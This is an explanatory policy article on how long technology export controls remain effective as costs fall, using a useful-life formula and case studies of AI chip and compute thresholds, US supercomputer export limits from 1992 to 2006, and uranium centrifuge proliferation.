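# How Long Technology Controls Last When the Technology Gets Cheaper

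## How a control's useful life is calculated

Governments restrict some technologies to keep them from people who might do great harm with them. Export licensing keeps advanced computers and chips from rival militaries. Treaties and supplier agreements limit who can enrich uranium, and many companies that make custom DNA check what their customers order. Some rules now also apply to training very large artificial intelligence (AI) models.

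These controls weaken as technologies get cheaper. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how a new capability is usually expensive at first, so wealthy people and large groups have it before anyone else, and how refinement then brings the cost down. A control's useful life runs from the day a government sets it until the people it targets can both afford and manage to get the capability some other way.

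Useful life measures delay, a more modest aim than denial, which succeeds only if the target never gets the capability. *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, concluded that export controls cannot completely block the spread of weapons of mass destruction, but can make a weapons program harder and more expensive, which gives other measures more time to work. The National Academies' *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls* combined the two aims, describing the purpose of Cold War controls as to "prevent or delay" improvements in Warsaw Pact forces. Arindam Goswami's *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes* points out that some governments want only a short delay, long enough to get the other side to negotiate.

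The value of a delay depends on how people use it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that societies should use the time to reduce the harm a capability does once it has spread. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy analyst Helen Toner makes a similar case and calls the available time the adaptation buffer. A podcast interview, Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*, defines it as the window between a capability's first demonstration and its wide availability. The buffer therefore starts before the control does, and a government that takes two years after the first demonstration to write its rule has already used two years of it.

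### The formula

Suppose that a capability costs C₀ today and that its cost falls at a steady rate g, the yearly fall in the natural logarithm of the cost. After t years it costs C₀ × e^(−gt). A cost that falls threefold a year, to a third of what it was, has g = ln 3, or about 1.1. A cost that falls 30% a year has g of about 0.36. The actor the control targets can spend B. The control stops working when the cost has come down to B, which takes

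T = ln(C₀/B) / g years.

If the actor's budget also grows, at a yearly logarithmic rate b, the falling cost and the rising budget both narrow the gap, so the divisor becomes g + b.

The formula is this reference's own and uses only two exponential trends that meet. The closest published calculation, on AI chips, is discussed below.

Suppose a capability costs $100 million and an actor, perhaps a small group without state backing, has $100,000. The capability costs 1,000 times the actor's budget, and ln 1,000 is about 6.9.

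| Yearly fall in cost | g | Useful life | Added if the control triples the actor's cost | Added if it multiplies the cost by ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.36 | 19.4 years | 3.1 years | 6.5 years |
| Threefold | 1.10 | 6.3 years | 1.0 year | 2.1 years |
| Tenfold | 2.30 | 3.0 years | 0.5 year | 1.0 year |

In the middle row, the cost falls to $33 million after one year, $11 million after two and about $137,000 after six, so the actor can afford it a few months into the seventh year.

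Budget growth matters most when the technology's price falls slowly. If an actor's budget doubles every year, the useful life falls from 19.4 years to 6.6 in the top row of the table, but only from 3.0 years to 2.3 in the bottom row. Useful life also depends on the size of the budget, so the same control has a different useful life for each actor it targets. Against a government agency with $10 million to spend, the gap in the example is only tenfold, and every useful life in the table shrinks to a third.

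### Why strictness buys so little time

The two right-hand columns of the table follow from the logarithm. A control that multiplies the actor's cost by m adds ln(m)/g years, whatever the starting gap. When costs fall threefold a year, tripling the actor's cost adds one year. Adding a second year requires tripling it again, to nine times the original, and adding ten years would require making the capability about 59,000 times as expensive, which no export rule does. Stricter controls add more time where costs fall slowly, but a looser control would last a long time there anyway.

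The United States bars the sale of advanced AI chips to China. In *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, Paul Scharre (2024) projected that by 2027 a developer limited to older chips would pay about ten times as much to train a leading model. He also assumed that algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing a developer needs to reach a given AI performance, doubles every 8.4 months. That makes g about 0.99 and the delay ln(10)/0.99, or 2.3 years. Scharre concluded that developers without the new chips would trail the leaders by two to three years. His tenfold figure assumes that the controls work perfectly, with no smuggling and no Chinese substitute, so the delay from chip costs alone should be shorter in practice. But he left out the engineering difficulty of training on older hardware, which would lengthen the delay.

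### What exactly the limit applies to

A government usually cares about a capability, such as the ability to design a weapon, but usually cannot measure it, so its rules apply to a measurable stand-in. US export rules for computers used millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) until 2006. For uranium enrichment, the standard measure is the separative work unit (SWU), which measures the effort needed to enrich a quantity of uranium. For AI, it is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, an outsider such as a cloud provider can verify it, and it rises with spending, so small developers escape most of the burden.

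A capability and the proxy used to control it get cheaper at different speeds. In October 2023 the Biden administration required companies to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 FLOP. Scharre estimated that a run of that size would cost $155 million in 2024 and still about $30 million in 2029, because only better hardware reduces the cost of a fixed number of operations. A model that performed as well as a 2024 model of that size would cost about $10 million by 2026 and less than $1 million by 2028, because algorithms improve too. At those rates, the formula shows that an actor with $1 million could not afford the run for about 15 years but could afford the equivalent model in less than four. A regulator who tracked only the price of the run would think the rule had more than a decade left when it had already stopped working.

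The binding level of a control is the cost, performance or quantity above which it applies. The formula also works with the binding level in place of B, and the gap then runs from what the capability needs today to that level. Scharre expected the most advanced models of the late 2020s to need about 10^28 FLOP, and estimated that algorithmic gains would take roughly five more years to bring the same performance under a 10^26 limit. The formula gives 4.7 years.

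All of this concerns a fixed-capability target, a policy aimed at one particular level of capability. A frontier target, a policy aimed at whatever is most advanced at the time, behaves differently. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of cheaper training. Under the access effect, more people can afford a given performance, and under the performance effect, a given budget buys better performance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures algorithmic progress in the same two ways. Since the richest developers also gain from the performance effect, they can stay ahead indefinitely while everything they did a few years ago becomes common. The US chip controls therefore look strong against a frontier target and weak against a fixed one. Scharre found that they would soon price restricted developers out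 of competing at the frontier but would delay any given capability by only a few years. As efficiency improves, the level at which a control binds must fall to keep covering a fixed danger, but must rise to stay at the frontier.

C₀ can mean either the cost of producing a capability from nothing or the price of buying it from someone who already has it, and the two may be far apart. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) gives an extreme case, in which a leading AI model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialized chips to train but then runs on a single cluster of only a few. If someone in the running example is willing to sell the $100 million capability for $1 million, the gap drops from a thousandfold to tenfold, and unless the control also blocks the sale, its useful life falls from 6.3 years to 2.1.

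### What the formula leaves out

Pilz and colleagues began with similar simplifying assumptions and then relaxed them: spending stays constant, everyone benefits equally from falling costs, and actors can use only what they make themselves. The formula can account for a growing budget, but the other two assumptions are more problematic.

The calculation should use the target's own g, because the target often doesn't have equal access to the decline. Scharre assumed that a restricted developer gets no new hardware and gains only from better algorithms, which at his rate would cut a cost about fiftyfold in four years. Yet in two of his worked cases, the restricted developer's cost falls two-hundredfold in four years, for example from more than $10 billion to around $50 million, which is the combined effect of his hardware and algorithm rates. With better algorithms alone, the model would still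 cost nearly $200 million.

The assumption that actors rely on their own work excludes theft, gifts and purchases. When a developer releases an open-weight model, an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, everyone gets the capability at once, and no later rule can take it back. Exporters outside the controlling country's jurisdiction may also sell a comparable item. This is called foreign availability, and Congress wrote the idea into US export law in 1969 and 1979.

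Daniel 

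## The view that fixed limits expire on schedule: computer exports, 1992 to 2006

A numerical limit stays fixed while the technology it controls improves. Anyone who knows how fast the technology is improving can therefore estimate, when a government sets the limit, how long it will work. The best support for this view comes from American controls on computer exports. The government raised its limit seven times between 1994 and 2002, and it commissioned researchers to determine what the limit should be and how long it could last.

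The controls began in 1984, when the United States and Japan, the main makers of supercomputers, agreed to coordinate their sales. For seven years they worked from a list of about ten named models. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart 1995), a Stanford University study for the Commerce and Defense Departments, explains that governments could keep track of these machines because they cost tens of millions of dollars, sold in small numbers and needed their makers' help to install and run. Personal computers were harder to track because factories around the world were making millions of them, and in January 1985 the Commerce Department gave up trying to control the IBM PC-XT and similar models.

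In 1991 the United States and Japan replaced the list with a performance limit of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which the Commerce Department put into its rules in 1992. Engineering workstations soon reached it. When President Clinton visited Silicon Graphics, a workstation maker, in early 1993, an employee asked him to lift the limit because the company's products had passed it. His administration proposed 2,000 MTOPS, but Japan would not go above 1,500, which became the limit in February 1994.

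### How the Stanford studies worked out an expiry date

Goodman and colleagues started from three conditions, which they called basic premises. First, some military problems must be impossible to solve well without a powerful computer. Second, some country that worries the United States must have the scientists and armed forces to use the answers. Third, the computers must have features that let governments control them. The control has no purpose if either of the first two conditions fails, and it cannot work if the third fails.

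The controllability condition gives a lower bound, which is the speed of the fastest computer that a target country can get regardless of the rules. The country might build that computer itself or obtain a Western one despite the controls. By 1995 Western machines had become faster than any that Russia, China or India built, so they set the bound.

The authors admitted that deciding which Western machines could not be controlled took judgment. They considered a machine's size, age and entry price, how many had been sold, whether dealers sold it, and whether an owner could add processors without the maker's help. A 1994 Silicon Graphics model cost $128,000 with two processors and $1.2 million with eighteen. Dealers had sold thousands of such machines, and a maker that still knew where a machine was might not know how powerful it had become.

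The study assumed that a new model becomes uncontrollable about two years after it goes on sale, once it has sold widely and a second-hand market has formed. This made forecasting much easier, because the machines that would be uncontrollable in 1997 were already on sale in 1995. The study put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995, about three times the limit then in force. It projected that the bound would reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

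They based the upper bound on military needs. They reviewed about 700 Defense Department computing projects and asked engineers on a few of them what the least powerful machine that could do the job was. It was often far less powerful than the one the engineers were using. The F-22 fighter, for instance, was designed on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a Congressional Research Service briefing by McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006).

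The computing power needed to solve a problem of a given size never increases, and better methods often reduce it. The lower bound therefore rises past the needs of one application after another, and limits on computers can then no longer keep those applications from anyone. By 1995 it had passed most of them, including the basic nuclear-weapon and code-breaking work that had justified the controls during the Cold War. Goodman and colleagues found two groups of applications still above it, one starting at about 7,000 MTOPS and another at about 10,000, which included military weather forecasting, battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles.

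A workable limit has to be above the performance of machines that anyone can get, or it burdens exporters and makes the control system look foolish. It also has to be low enough to cover the applications that the government can still protect. In mid-1995 that range ran from about 4,200 to 7,000 MTOPS, and a limit at the top of it would have given up very few applications beyond those already lost at 4,000.

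The formula for useful life gives the same expiry date as the study if the gap is measured from the speed of the fastest uncontrollable machine up to the limit, and g is the yearly logarithmic growth rate of that speed.

A rise from 4,200 MTOPS in June 1995 to 7,500 between the end of 1996 and the end of 1997 gives a g of 0.39 to 0.23. At that rate, a limit of 7,000 would last 1.3 to 2.2 years and expire between the autumn of 1996 and the summer of 1997. Goodman and colleagues also expected the lower bound to pass 7,000 in 1997. Doubling the limit to 14,000 would have added only 1.8 to 3 years and released all of the first group of applications and part of the second.

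The study considered detailed projections unreliable much more than a year ahead. It advised the government to recalculate both bounds at least every twelve months, which falls short of a rule that lapses automatically. If machines became uncontrollable one year after launch instead of two, which the study considered possible, the dates would come earlier.

Three years later Goodman and Wolcott, now with Patrick Homer, repeated the exercise in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*. They concluded that a gap between the bounds remained, so controls on hardware were still viable, but that the controls were much weaker than before. Fast computers had many military uses, but it was getting hard to find one that was vital to security, that a country of concern would actually pursue, and that depended on a computer the government could still control.

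### How long the limits lasted

In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four groups with different limits. For civilian buyers in the group that included China, Russia and India, it set the limit at 7,000 MTOPS, the edge of the first cluster of military applications in the Stanford study. The table lists the limits in order, with those from 1996 on dated by announcement.

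| Limit (MTOPS) | Set | Replaced | Time in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 195 | 1992 | February 1994 | about 2 years |
| 1,500 | February 1994 | January 1996 | 23 months |
| 7,000 | January 1996 | July 1999 | 42 months |
| 12,300 | July 1999 | February 2000 | 7 months |
| 20,000 | February 2000 | August 2000 | 7 months |
| 28,000 | August 2000 | January 2001 | 4 months |
| 85,000 | January 2001 | January 2002 | 12 months |
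| 190,000 | January 2002 | April 2006, with a new unit | 51 months |

The first two figures defined a supercomputer for exports in general, so the comparable series starts in 1996. From 2001 the limit also covered military buyers, because the government had stopped treating them separately. Between January 1996 and January 2002 the limit rose 27-fold, which is 4.8 doublings in 72 months, or one every 15 months.

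Ordinary computers improved at about the same rate. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), put a personal computer of 1998 at about 408 MTOPS. McLoughlin and Fergusson put most new desktops of 2004 at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. These figures imply that performance doubled every 15 to 19 months. The 1998 machine was already twice as powerful as the 1992 threshold for a supercomputer, and many 2004 desktops would have needed an export licence for China under the 1996 limit.

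Year by year, though, the limit and the technology changed at very different rates. The 7,000 limit stayed in force for 42 months, although by the Stanford calculation it would be useful only until the summer of 1997 at the latest, so for at least two years it was law but not much of an obstacle. The government then raised the limit fifteenfold in 30 months, doubling it about every eight months, much faster than computers were improving. The limits stopped being useful on schedule, but the government did not change them on that schedule.

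In 1996 the government also set a limit of 2,000 MTOPS for buyers in the same countries who had links to the military or to weapons programs. By the same standard, that limit was obsolete from the start because it was less than half the lower bound. Officials could not explain to GAO how they had chosen it.

### Many cheap machines instead of one

All these limits applied to single computers. By the mid-1990s users could get similar power from a cluster, a group of ordinary computers linked by a network and software to work as one system. Goodman and colleagues observed that a cluster is only as controllable as its most controllable part. Most clusters had no controllable part, since the workstations, networks and software were all either sold openly or given away.

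They nevertheless left clusters out of the lower bound. The networks of the time were ten to a hundred times worse than the links inside a large computer at moving data between processors. This matters little when a problem splits into independent pieces, as much image analysis does, but a great deal in weather prediction, where the processors constantly need each other's results. Tests by Timothy Mattson of Intel often showed reasonable gains with 8 to 12 machines but seldom with more.

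For problems that can be split among machines, leaving clusters out made the limits look far more durable than they were. If sixteen machines work together at half efficiency, they do the work of eight, so the lower bound for these problems is eight times as high. That is three doublings, and at 15 months each, a limit on single machines loses almost four years of useful life. The 7,000 limit had at most two years of useful life, so for these problems it had expired before the government set it.

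Better networks then let clusters handle more kinds of problems. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that between December 2000 and April 2001, GAO, the Defense Department's science advisers and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, all recommended abandoning MTOPS. The think tank wanted no replacement, arguing that no single figure could describe what a computer system could do. President Clinton said in January 2001 that he favoured ending the controls because there was no meaningful standard, but a 1997 law required him to keep them.

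MTOPS was also a poor measure of single machines. It counted theoretical speed and left out memory and, for the most part, the links between processors, so two computers with the same rating could differ widely in what they could do. In December 2005 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which the United States, Japan, Germany and other states coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods, agreed to use adjusted peak performance instead. This measures how fast a machine does high-precision arithmetic, in weighted teraflops, or trillions of operations a second. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Export Controls* records that the United States adopted the measure on April 24, 2006, and set the control level at 0.75 weighted teraflops. Critics of a switch to teraflops had already objected that it would only replace one measure of speed with another.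 The new limit was also a fixed number, like the earlier ones and like later limits on chips and AI training compute.

### The case against the Stanford method

GAO did not accept that the 1995 study had shown any computer to be beyond control. GAO said the study named six factors but gave only vague thresholds for them. For example, the study put the number of units too large to track anywhere from 200 to several thousand. It also called the cost of stopping leaks intolerable without estimating it. When GAO asked government agencies, they had no evidence that countries of concern had secretly upgraded American machines past the limits.

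The lack of known upgrades is weak evidence, because few exported computers were checked. Embassy staff had checked 20 in three years, special teams visited 19 more sites in 1997, and China allowed no checks before June 1998. Meanwhile, 17 American computers had illegally reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. GAO's complaint about the vague thresholds is harder to answer, because the expiry dates depend on where the lower bound starts. An expert chose that starting point, and another expert could reasonably have put it a year earlier or later.

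The two sides also disagreed about foreign availability. Under the Export Administration Act of 1979, an item has foreign availability when sources outside the United States supply it to controlled destinations without restriction, in enough quantity and at good enough quality to make the control ineffective. In a companion report the same month, GAO found that computers above 2,000 MTOPS did not meet this definition. Only three Japanese firms competed with American makers worldwide, and two of them had sold nothing to China's group of countries. One German firm had made a few sales there. American exporters could not name any sale there that they had lost to a foreign rival. The best computers that China, India and Russia built themselves ran at about 2,000 to 2,500 MTOPS, though China claimed 13,000 for its newest.

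The Commerce Department replied that foreign availability was a "Cold War concept" that made little sense in global markets. GAO answered that the concept was still in the law, and that in March of that year Commerce itself had told Congress to set control levels above foreign availability.

They were arguing about different questions. The legal test counts only supply from outside the United States, while Goodman and colleagues were mostly counting American machines that moved through dealers and second-hand markets. They had written that the fastest systems foreign users could readily get were now likely to be Western. Both findings can be true, because China had no foreign substitute for an American computer but did not need one if it could get American machines. If the supply was American, part of it was a matter of US choice. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, then a separate US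 agency, told GAO that the United States had helped create foreign availability by transferring computers and parts.

The government had also asked the Stanford team to assess what countries of concern could do with fast computers, but the team did not. Its principal author told GAO that the government did not systematically collect the necessary data, which the 1995 study had recommended it start doing. The team also had only about three months. This is a fair defence of the researchers, but it doesn't excuse the officials who raised the limits without a threat assessment of their own. The Energy Department finished a study of nuclear weapons programs in June 1998, two and a half years after the limits were raised. It found that faster computers would help China's program most. How much they helped any country depended on the complexity of the weapon and, even more, on whether the country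 had good test data.

Goodman and colleagues had measured what American engineers needed, but nobody had checked whether Chinese or Russian engineers needed the same. This makes the upper bound less reliable but doesn't affect the expiry dates, which depend only on the lower bound. Goodman and colleagues conceded that scientists with poor hardware sometimes find methods that get by with less, which would lower the upper bound and further narrow the range between the bounds.

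In their 1998 study, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer suggested that the government could review each computer at the highest speed it could ever reach, instead of the speed at which it left the factory. Later upgrades would then no longer be a concern. GAO recommended evaluating this option and later reported that the agencies had not done so.

Congress made a different criticism in May 1999, when a House select committee chaired by Representative Christopher Cox published its report on technology transfers to China. The committee judged that China had been using high-performance computers for nuclear weapons work. It found that computer exports to China had grown and that Chinese users were linking lower-end machines into clusters. China had resisted inspections, and its private and state firms were so hard to tell apart that exporters could not distinguish civilian buyers from military ones.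 The committee wanted tighter controls, including yearly threat assessments and lower limits for China if it refused inspections.

The finding about clusters supports the Stanford account more than the committee's remedy. If Chinese users could exceed the limit by combining machines below it, a somewhat lower limit would have made them combine a few more. The findings about inspections and disguised buyers are different, because better enforcement might have slowed the leak and so lowered the bound.

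### Did the limits fail, or did industry lobby them away?

Industry lobbied, and Goodman and colleagues wrote that the government tended to put off reviews until pressure from computer makers built up. The 1993 proposal for 2,000 MTOPS came from a committee whose job was to promote exports, and the Commerce Department paid for the 1995 study. The government reportedly chose the 190,000 MTOPS limit in 2002 after Intel launched its Itanium chip, and McLoughlin and Fergusson note that a popular server with 32 of those chips ran at exactly that speed.

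Exporters also benefited quickly. Between fiscal years 1995 and 1997, export licences for high-performance computers fell from 395 to 42, while exports of these computers rose from 301 to 3,330. GAO cautioned that the new limits might not explain all of the change.

Through the 1990s the limits lagged behind the technology, whereas they would be expected to run ahead of it if lobbying alone had set them. By mid-1995, half a year before the government replaced it, the 1,500 limit was about a third of the lower bound. By the Stanford dates, the 7,000 limit had expired at least two years before it was replaced. The new limit of 12,300 was probably also too low, if the lower bound passed 16,000 by the end of 1999 as forecast.

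The jumps after 2000 are harder to explain this way. If the lower bound was 16,000 at the end of 1999 and kept doubling every 21 months, the faster of the two rates in the 1995 forecast, it would have reached about 35,000 in January 2002, less than a fifth of the new limit. The 16,000 was a minimum, so the true figure may have been higher, but probably not five times higher. By the original method, which counted single machines, the government raised the limit more than it had to.

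The increases look less generous when the limits are compared with ordinary computers. The limit equalled the raw speed of about 17 new personal computers in 1998 and 16 to 32 in 2004. Both figures date from two to three years after the most recent increase, so they are comparable, and they suggest that the limit ended up about as far above the mass market as before. This ratio became the relevant measure once clusters of cheap machines worked well. Computer makers probably influenced the dates and exact figures, but improving technology would have forced the limits up anyway.

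Congress meanwhile resisted loosening the controls. The 1997 law made exporters notify the government of every sale above 2,000 MTOPS to the group of countries that included China, and it required officials to visit each such computer after delivery. The president could raise the notification level only by sending Congress a justification and then waiting six months. If computing power doubles every 15 months, it rises by about a third in that time. By January 2002 the backlog of visits had reached about 700, including some to computers that were no longer advanced enough for the government to control. In May 2003 the House rejected a repeal of these requirements by 217 votes to 207.

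## The view that price is seldom what stops a program: gas centrifuges

The formula for useful life accounts for what a target can afford but not whether it can use what it buys. This omission mattered less for computers, because an exported machine arrives ready to run, but a weapons program can take decades to turn its equipment into a working capability. Libya bought everything that A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, offered on the black market for making a bomb. After Libya gave up the project in 2003, inspectors found much of the merchandise still in its packing crates, according to *Botching the Bomb* (Hymans 2012).

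Khan mainly sold parts and blueprints for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges became cheap decades ago, but few of the states that could build them have built bombs. Scholars disagree about why. Some stress skills that can't be written down, while Hymans blames bad management. The nuclear engineer Scott Kemp (2014) concluded in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge without foreign help, and that policy should therefore turn to why states want the bomb.

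### Skills that nobody can write down

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that weapons design depends on tacit knowledge, which exists in people and not in words, equations or diagrams. In a newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they compared this knowledge to knowing how to ride a bicycle, which most people can do but hardly anyone could teach from a list of instructions.

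Their evidence comes from the first bomb programs. The Manhattan Project's physicists expected the design work to be easy once they had enough plutonium or enriched uranium, and one of them advised Edward Teller not to bother joining the Los Alamos laboratory. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American bomb. Soviet designers set out to copy it, with Stalin's full backing, and took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Britain took longer still, although several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb.

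The Soviet Union's four years included building a plutonium industry in a country wrecked by war, as MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge, so they don't measure missing skill alone. The historian Michael Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, describes a comparison that comes closer to isolating skill. In 1952 the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, whose designers had access to everything Los Alamos had written down. Their first two tests failed, one so badly that the tower holding the device was left standing. A lack of money, materials or documents cannot explain these failures, though the group's ambition can partly explain them, because it was deliberately trying unfamiliar designs.

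Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge seldom stops a program but leads to more early failures, higher costs and a longer wait. He also points out that skills get built into products. The first laboratories to use the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, each depended on one technician with "golden hands", but later they bought a machine and needed only training on it. MacKenzie and Spinardi likewise did not rule out that people willing to take short cuts could build a crude device fairly quickly.

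Skill can also be lost. MacKenzie and Spinardi found only a few dozen fully experienced nuclear weapon designers left in the United States, and argued that if they had no successors, anyone who wanted the weapons again would have to reinvent them. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, builds on this by treating the loss of tacit knowledge as one way to make disarmament hard to undo.

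Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes a related case about biological weapons in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). She argues that a program's success depends more on expertise, and on an organisation that lets people share it, than on materials and equipment. Secrecy makes sharing it harder because it separates a program's staff from each other and from colleagues outside.

The formula can include learning as an extra term. If an actor must wait T years until it can afford the equipment, and then needs L years to learn to use it, it gets the capability after T + L years. In the running example, with costs falling threefold a year, T is 6.3 years, so seven years of learning would more than double the wait. A control should be credited only with the part of L that it causes, for instance by keeping experienced foreigners away, because the actor would need the rest of that time anyway.

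### Why spending did not buy results

Hymans, a political scientist, counts seven countries that launched dedicated nuclear weapons projects before 1970. All seven succeeded, in about seven years on average. Ten more had launched projects by 2012. Three of these succeeded, after an average of about 17 years, six failed, and Iran's was unresolved. If technology and know-how were what mattered, projects should have sped up as both spread.

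Luck is an unlikely explanation. If all sixteen finished projects had been equally likely to succeed, the chance of the seven earliest all being among the ten successes would be about one in a hundred.

Hymans attributes the difference to how states run large organisations. A bomb project needs many highly trained people to cooperate and think for themselves, and managers get this by respecting their professional judgment. Leaders of the later projects more often relied on greed and fear. Wealth explains much less, since China succeeded after a famine, while oil-rich Iraq and Libya spent vast sums over decades and failed.

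Iraq is his main case. In the mid-1980s Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, took control of the nuclear program. In 1987 Kamel asked the head of the centrifuge team how long the first machine would take. The man thought it would take two years but said one because he was afraid, and Kamel gave him 45 days. The team rushed out a costly machine, which broke on its first run. Kamel also made rival teams repeat each other's work and demanded abrupt changes of technique. By the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had spent $1 billion over ten years without producing any weapons-grade uranium.

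Hymans doesn't accept that treaties and export controls caused the slowdown. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, became a formidable obstacle only in the 1990s, when governments expanded its export-control lists and inspectors began acting "more like detectives". By then, projects had already been slow for twenty years.

But the later projects differed from the earlier ones in more than management. Many ran in secret, some in states that had promised under the NPT not to seek weapons, and secrecy causes some of the same faults that Hymans blames on dictators. He concedes that nobody can measure the quality of state institutions precisely. A program that failed is also likely to look badly run in hindsight.

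Hymans's account did better than the official forecasts. Most American and Israeli estimates in the 1990s had Iran getting a bomb by 2000. Officials later moved the date to 2005, then 2010, then 2015, but Iran had no bomb by any of them. When Hymans was writing, Iran had reached 20% enrichment after 25 years of work. It reached 60% in 2021, so the program kept advancing despite the faults he described.

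### What enrichment costs

Uranium-235, the isotope that enrichment concentrates, makes up about 0.7% of uranium as mined. Most power reactors need 3 to 5%, and weapons-grade uranium is around 90%. The number of separative work units (SWU) needed to reach a given level depends on how much uranium a plant handles and how far it changes the uranium's composition. Two plants can do the same number of SWU with very different amounts of electricity, because a SWU isn't a unit of energy.

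The first large plants used gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through porous barriers repeatedly. This takes roughly 2,400 kilowatt-hours of electricity per SWU, compared with about 50 for a modern centrifuge plant. At five cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for one SWU costs $120 by diffusion and $2.50 by centrifuge. Houston Wood, Alexander Glaser and Kemp wrote in Physics Today (2008) that a diffusion plant uses 10,000 watts per square metre and a centrifuge plant about 160, comparable to an average food-service building. The last two big diffusion plants, in France and the United States, had closed by 2013.

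Kemp (2014) compares the wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, with a centrifuge plant that could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. Milan (2025) reproduces the passage in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*.

| | Oak Ridge diffusion plant, 1945 | Small centrifuge plant |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | about 12,000 at its peak | a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians |
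| Size | 44 acres under one roof | a high-school cafeteria |
| Electricity | nearly three times Detroit's use | one diesel generator |

Kemp estimated that such a centrifuge plant might cost as little as $20 million in 2014. Oak Ridge cost roughly $500 million at the time, which is more than 300 times as much after inflation. Oak Ridge had a far larger output, so the cost per SWU fell by much less, but for a state that wants its first bomb, the cost of the smallest workable plant matters more.

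Kemp writes that by the 1960s the enrichment challenge "had changed completely", so most of the 300-fold fall came from a change of technique within about two decades. A steady fall over those 69 years would give g of only about 0.08. A curve fitted in 1955 to the cost of diffusion plants would not have predicted this drop.

### The price of a SWU went down and then up

Utilities buy enrichment on a world market, so it also has a price. Through the 1990s and early 2000s the spot price was mostly between $80 and $110 per SWU, and by 2010 it had reached about $160. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Japan shut down its reactors and enrichers had spare capacity. The price fell below $40 in 2018. It rose steeply after Russia, the largest supplier, invaded Ukraine in 2022 and Western utilities looked for other suppliers. The United States banned Russian enriched uranium in 2024, with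 waivers, and by the end of that year the price was about $190.

The price of a SWU fell from $160 to $40 in eight years, which gives g of about 0.17. An analyst who put that rate into the formula in 2018 would have expected a price of about $14 by 2024, and would have been wrong by a factor of more than ten. The market had gone from a glut to a shortage, partly because governments chose to stop buying from Russia, while centrifuges had not become harder to build. The SWU price is therefore a poor guide to how long a control on centrifuges will last, and a state that sellers will not supply has to pay for its own plant whatever the spot price is.

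Price matters little even to peaceful users. Wood, Glaser and Kemp estimated in Physics Today that if enrichment at a national plant cost three times the market price, the final cost of nuclear power would rise by less than 10%, a small premium for a secure fuel supply. This has hampered efforts to talk countries out of building their own plants on grounds of cost. A plant that can fuel one commercial-sized reactor can also make material for dozens of weapons a year, so no limit on SWU capacity can allow the first use and prevent the second. Cheaper techniques would worsen the problem, but laser enrichment, the proposed successor, has yet to displace the centrifuge.

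### Kemp's study of twenty countries

Kemp asked whether today's controls would have stopped the countries that developed centrifuges in the past. He studied centrifuge development in twenty countries, drawing on formerly secret American and British government studies. *3 Questions*, an MIT News interview with him, gives the number of programs as 21 and adds that his team interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran.

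Kemp found that access to technology was once a real barrier but slowly stopped being one in the 1970s and 1980s. Fourteen countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources, and Nextgov's *Expert* quotes his judgment that "many or most of today's developing countries" could arguably muster them. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, counts thirteen of the twenty countries as having built enrichment facilities without outside help. The two figures may measure slightly different things, but a difference of one country does not affect Kemp's argument.

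Kemp attributes the change to growing industrial ability rather than falling cost. The basic centrifuge dates from the 1960s and its requirements have stayed the same, but industry has advanced in the countries that might want one. In the formula, C₀ stays fixed while the actor's budget B rises, so the gap closes at the rate b. For example, a country that had a third of the industrial ability it needed in 1960, and whose ability grew 5% a year, would have had enough by 1982, about when Kemp says the barrier disappeared.

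Nextgov reports that Kemp still considers export controls useful for limiting high-performance centrifuges and other routes to the bomb. But he thought the main effort should go to making states want nuclear weapons less, by reducing the threats they face and making the weapons a source of shame instead of status. In the interview he noted that most states that could build a bomb had not done so. Many have close security and trade ties with the United States and would lose more than they gained by building one.

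Iraq spent fifty times Kemp's estimate for a small plant, before allowing for inflation, and got no weapons-grade uranium. It should have had little trouble if the control had stopped working by the 1980s. Some of the money went to other techniques, and a state learning to build a plant also pays for its failures. Still, a gap that large is hard to explain by price, and Kemp doesn't try to. He names Libya, and possibly Iraq, as states whose own institutions held them back, and expects the same to be true of a small number of others.

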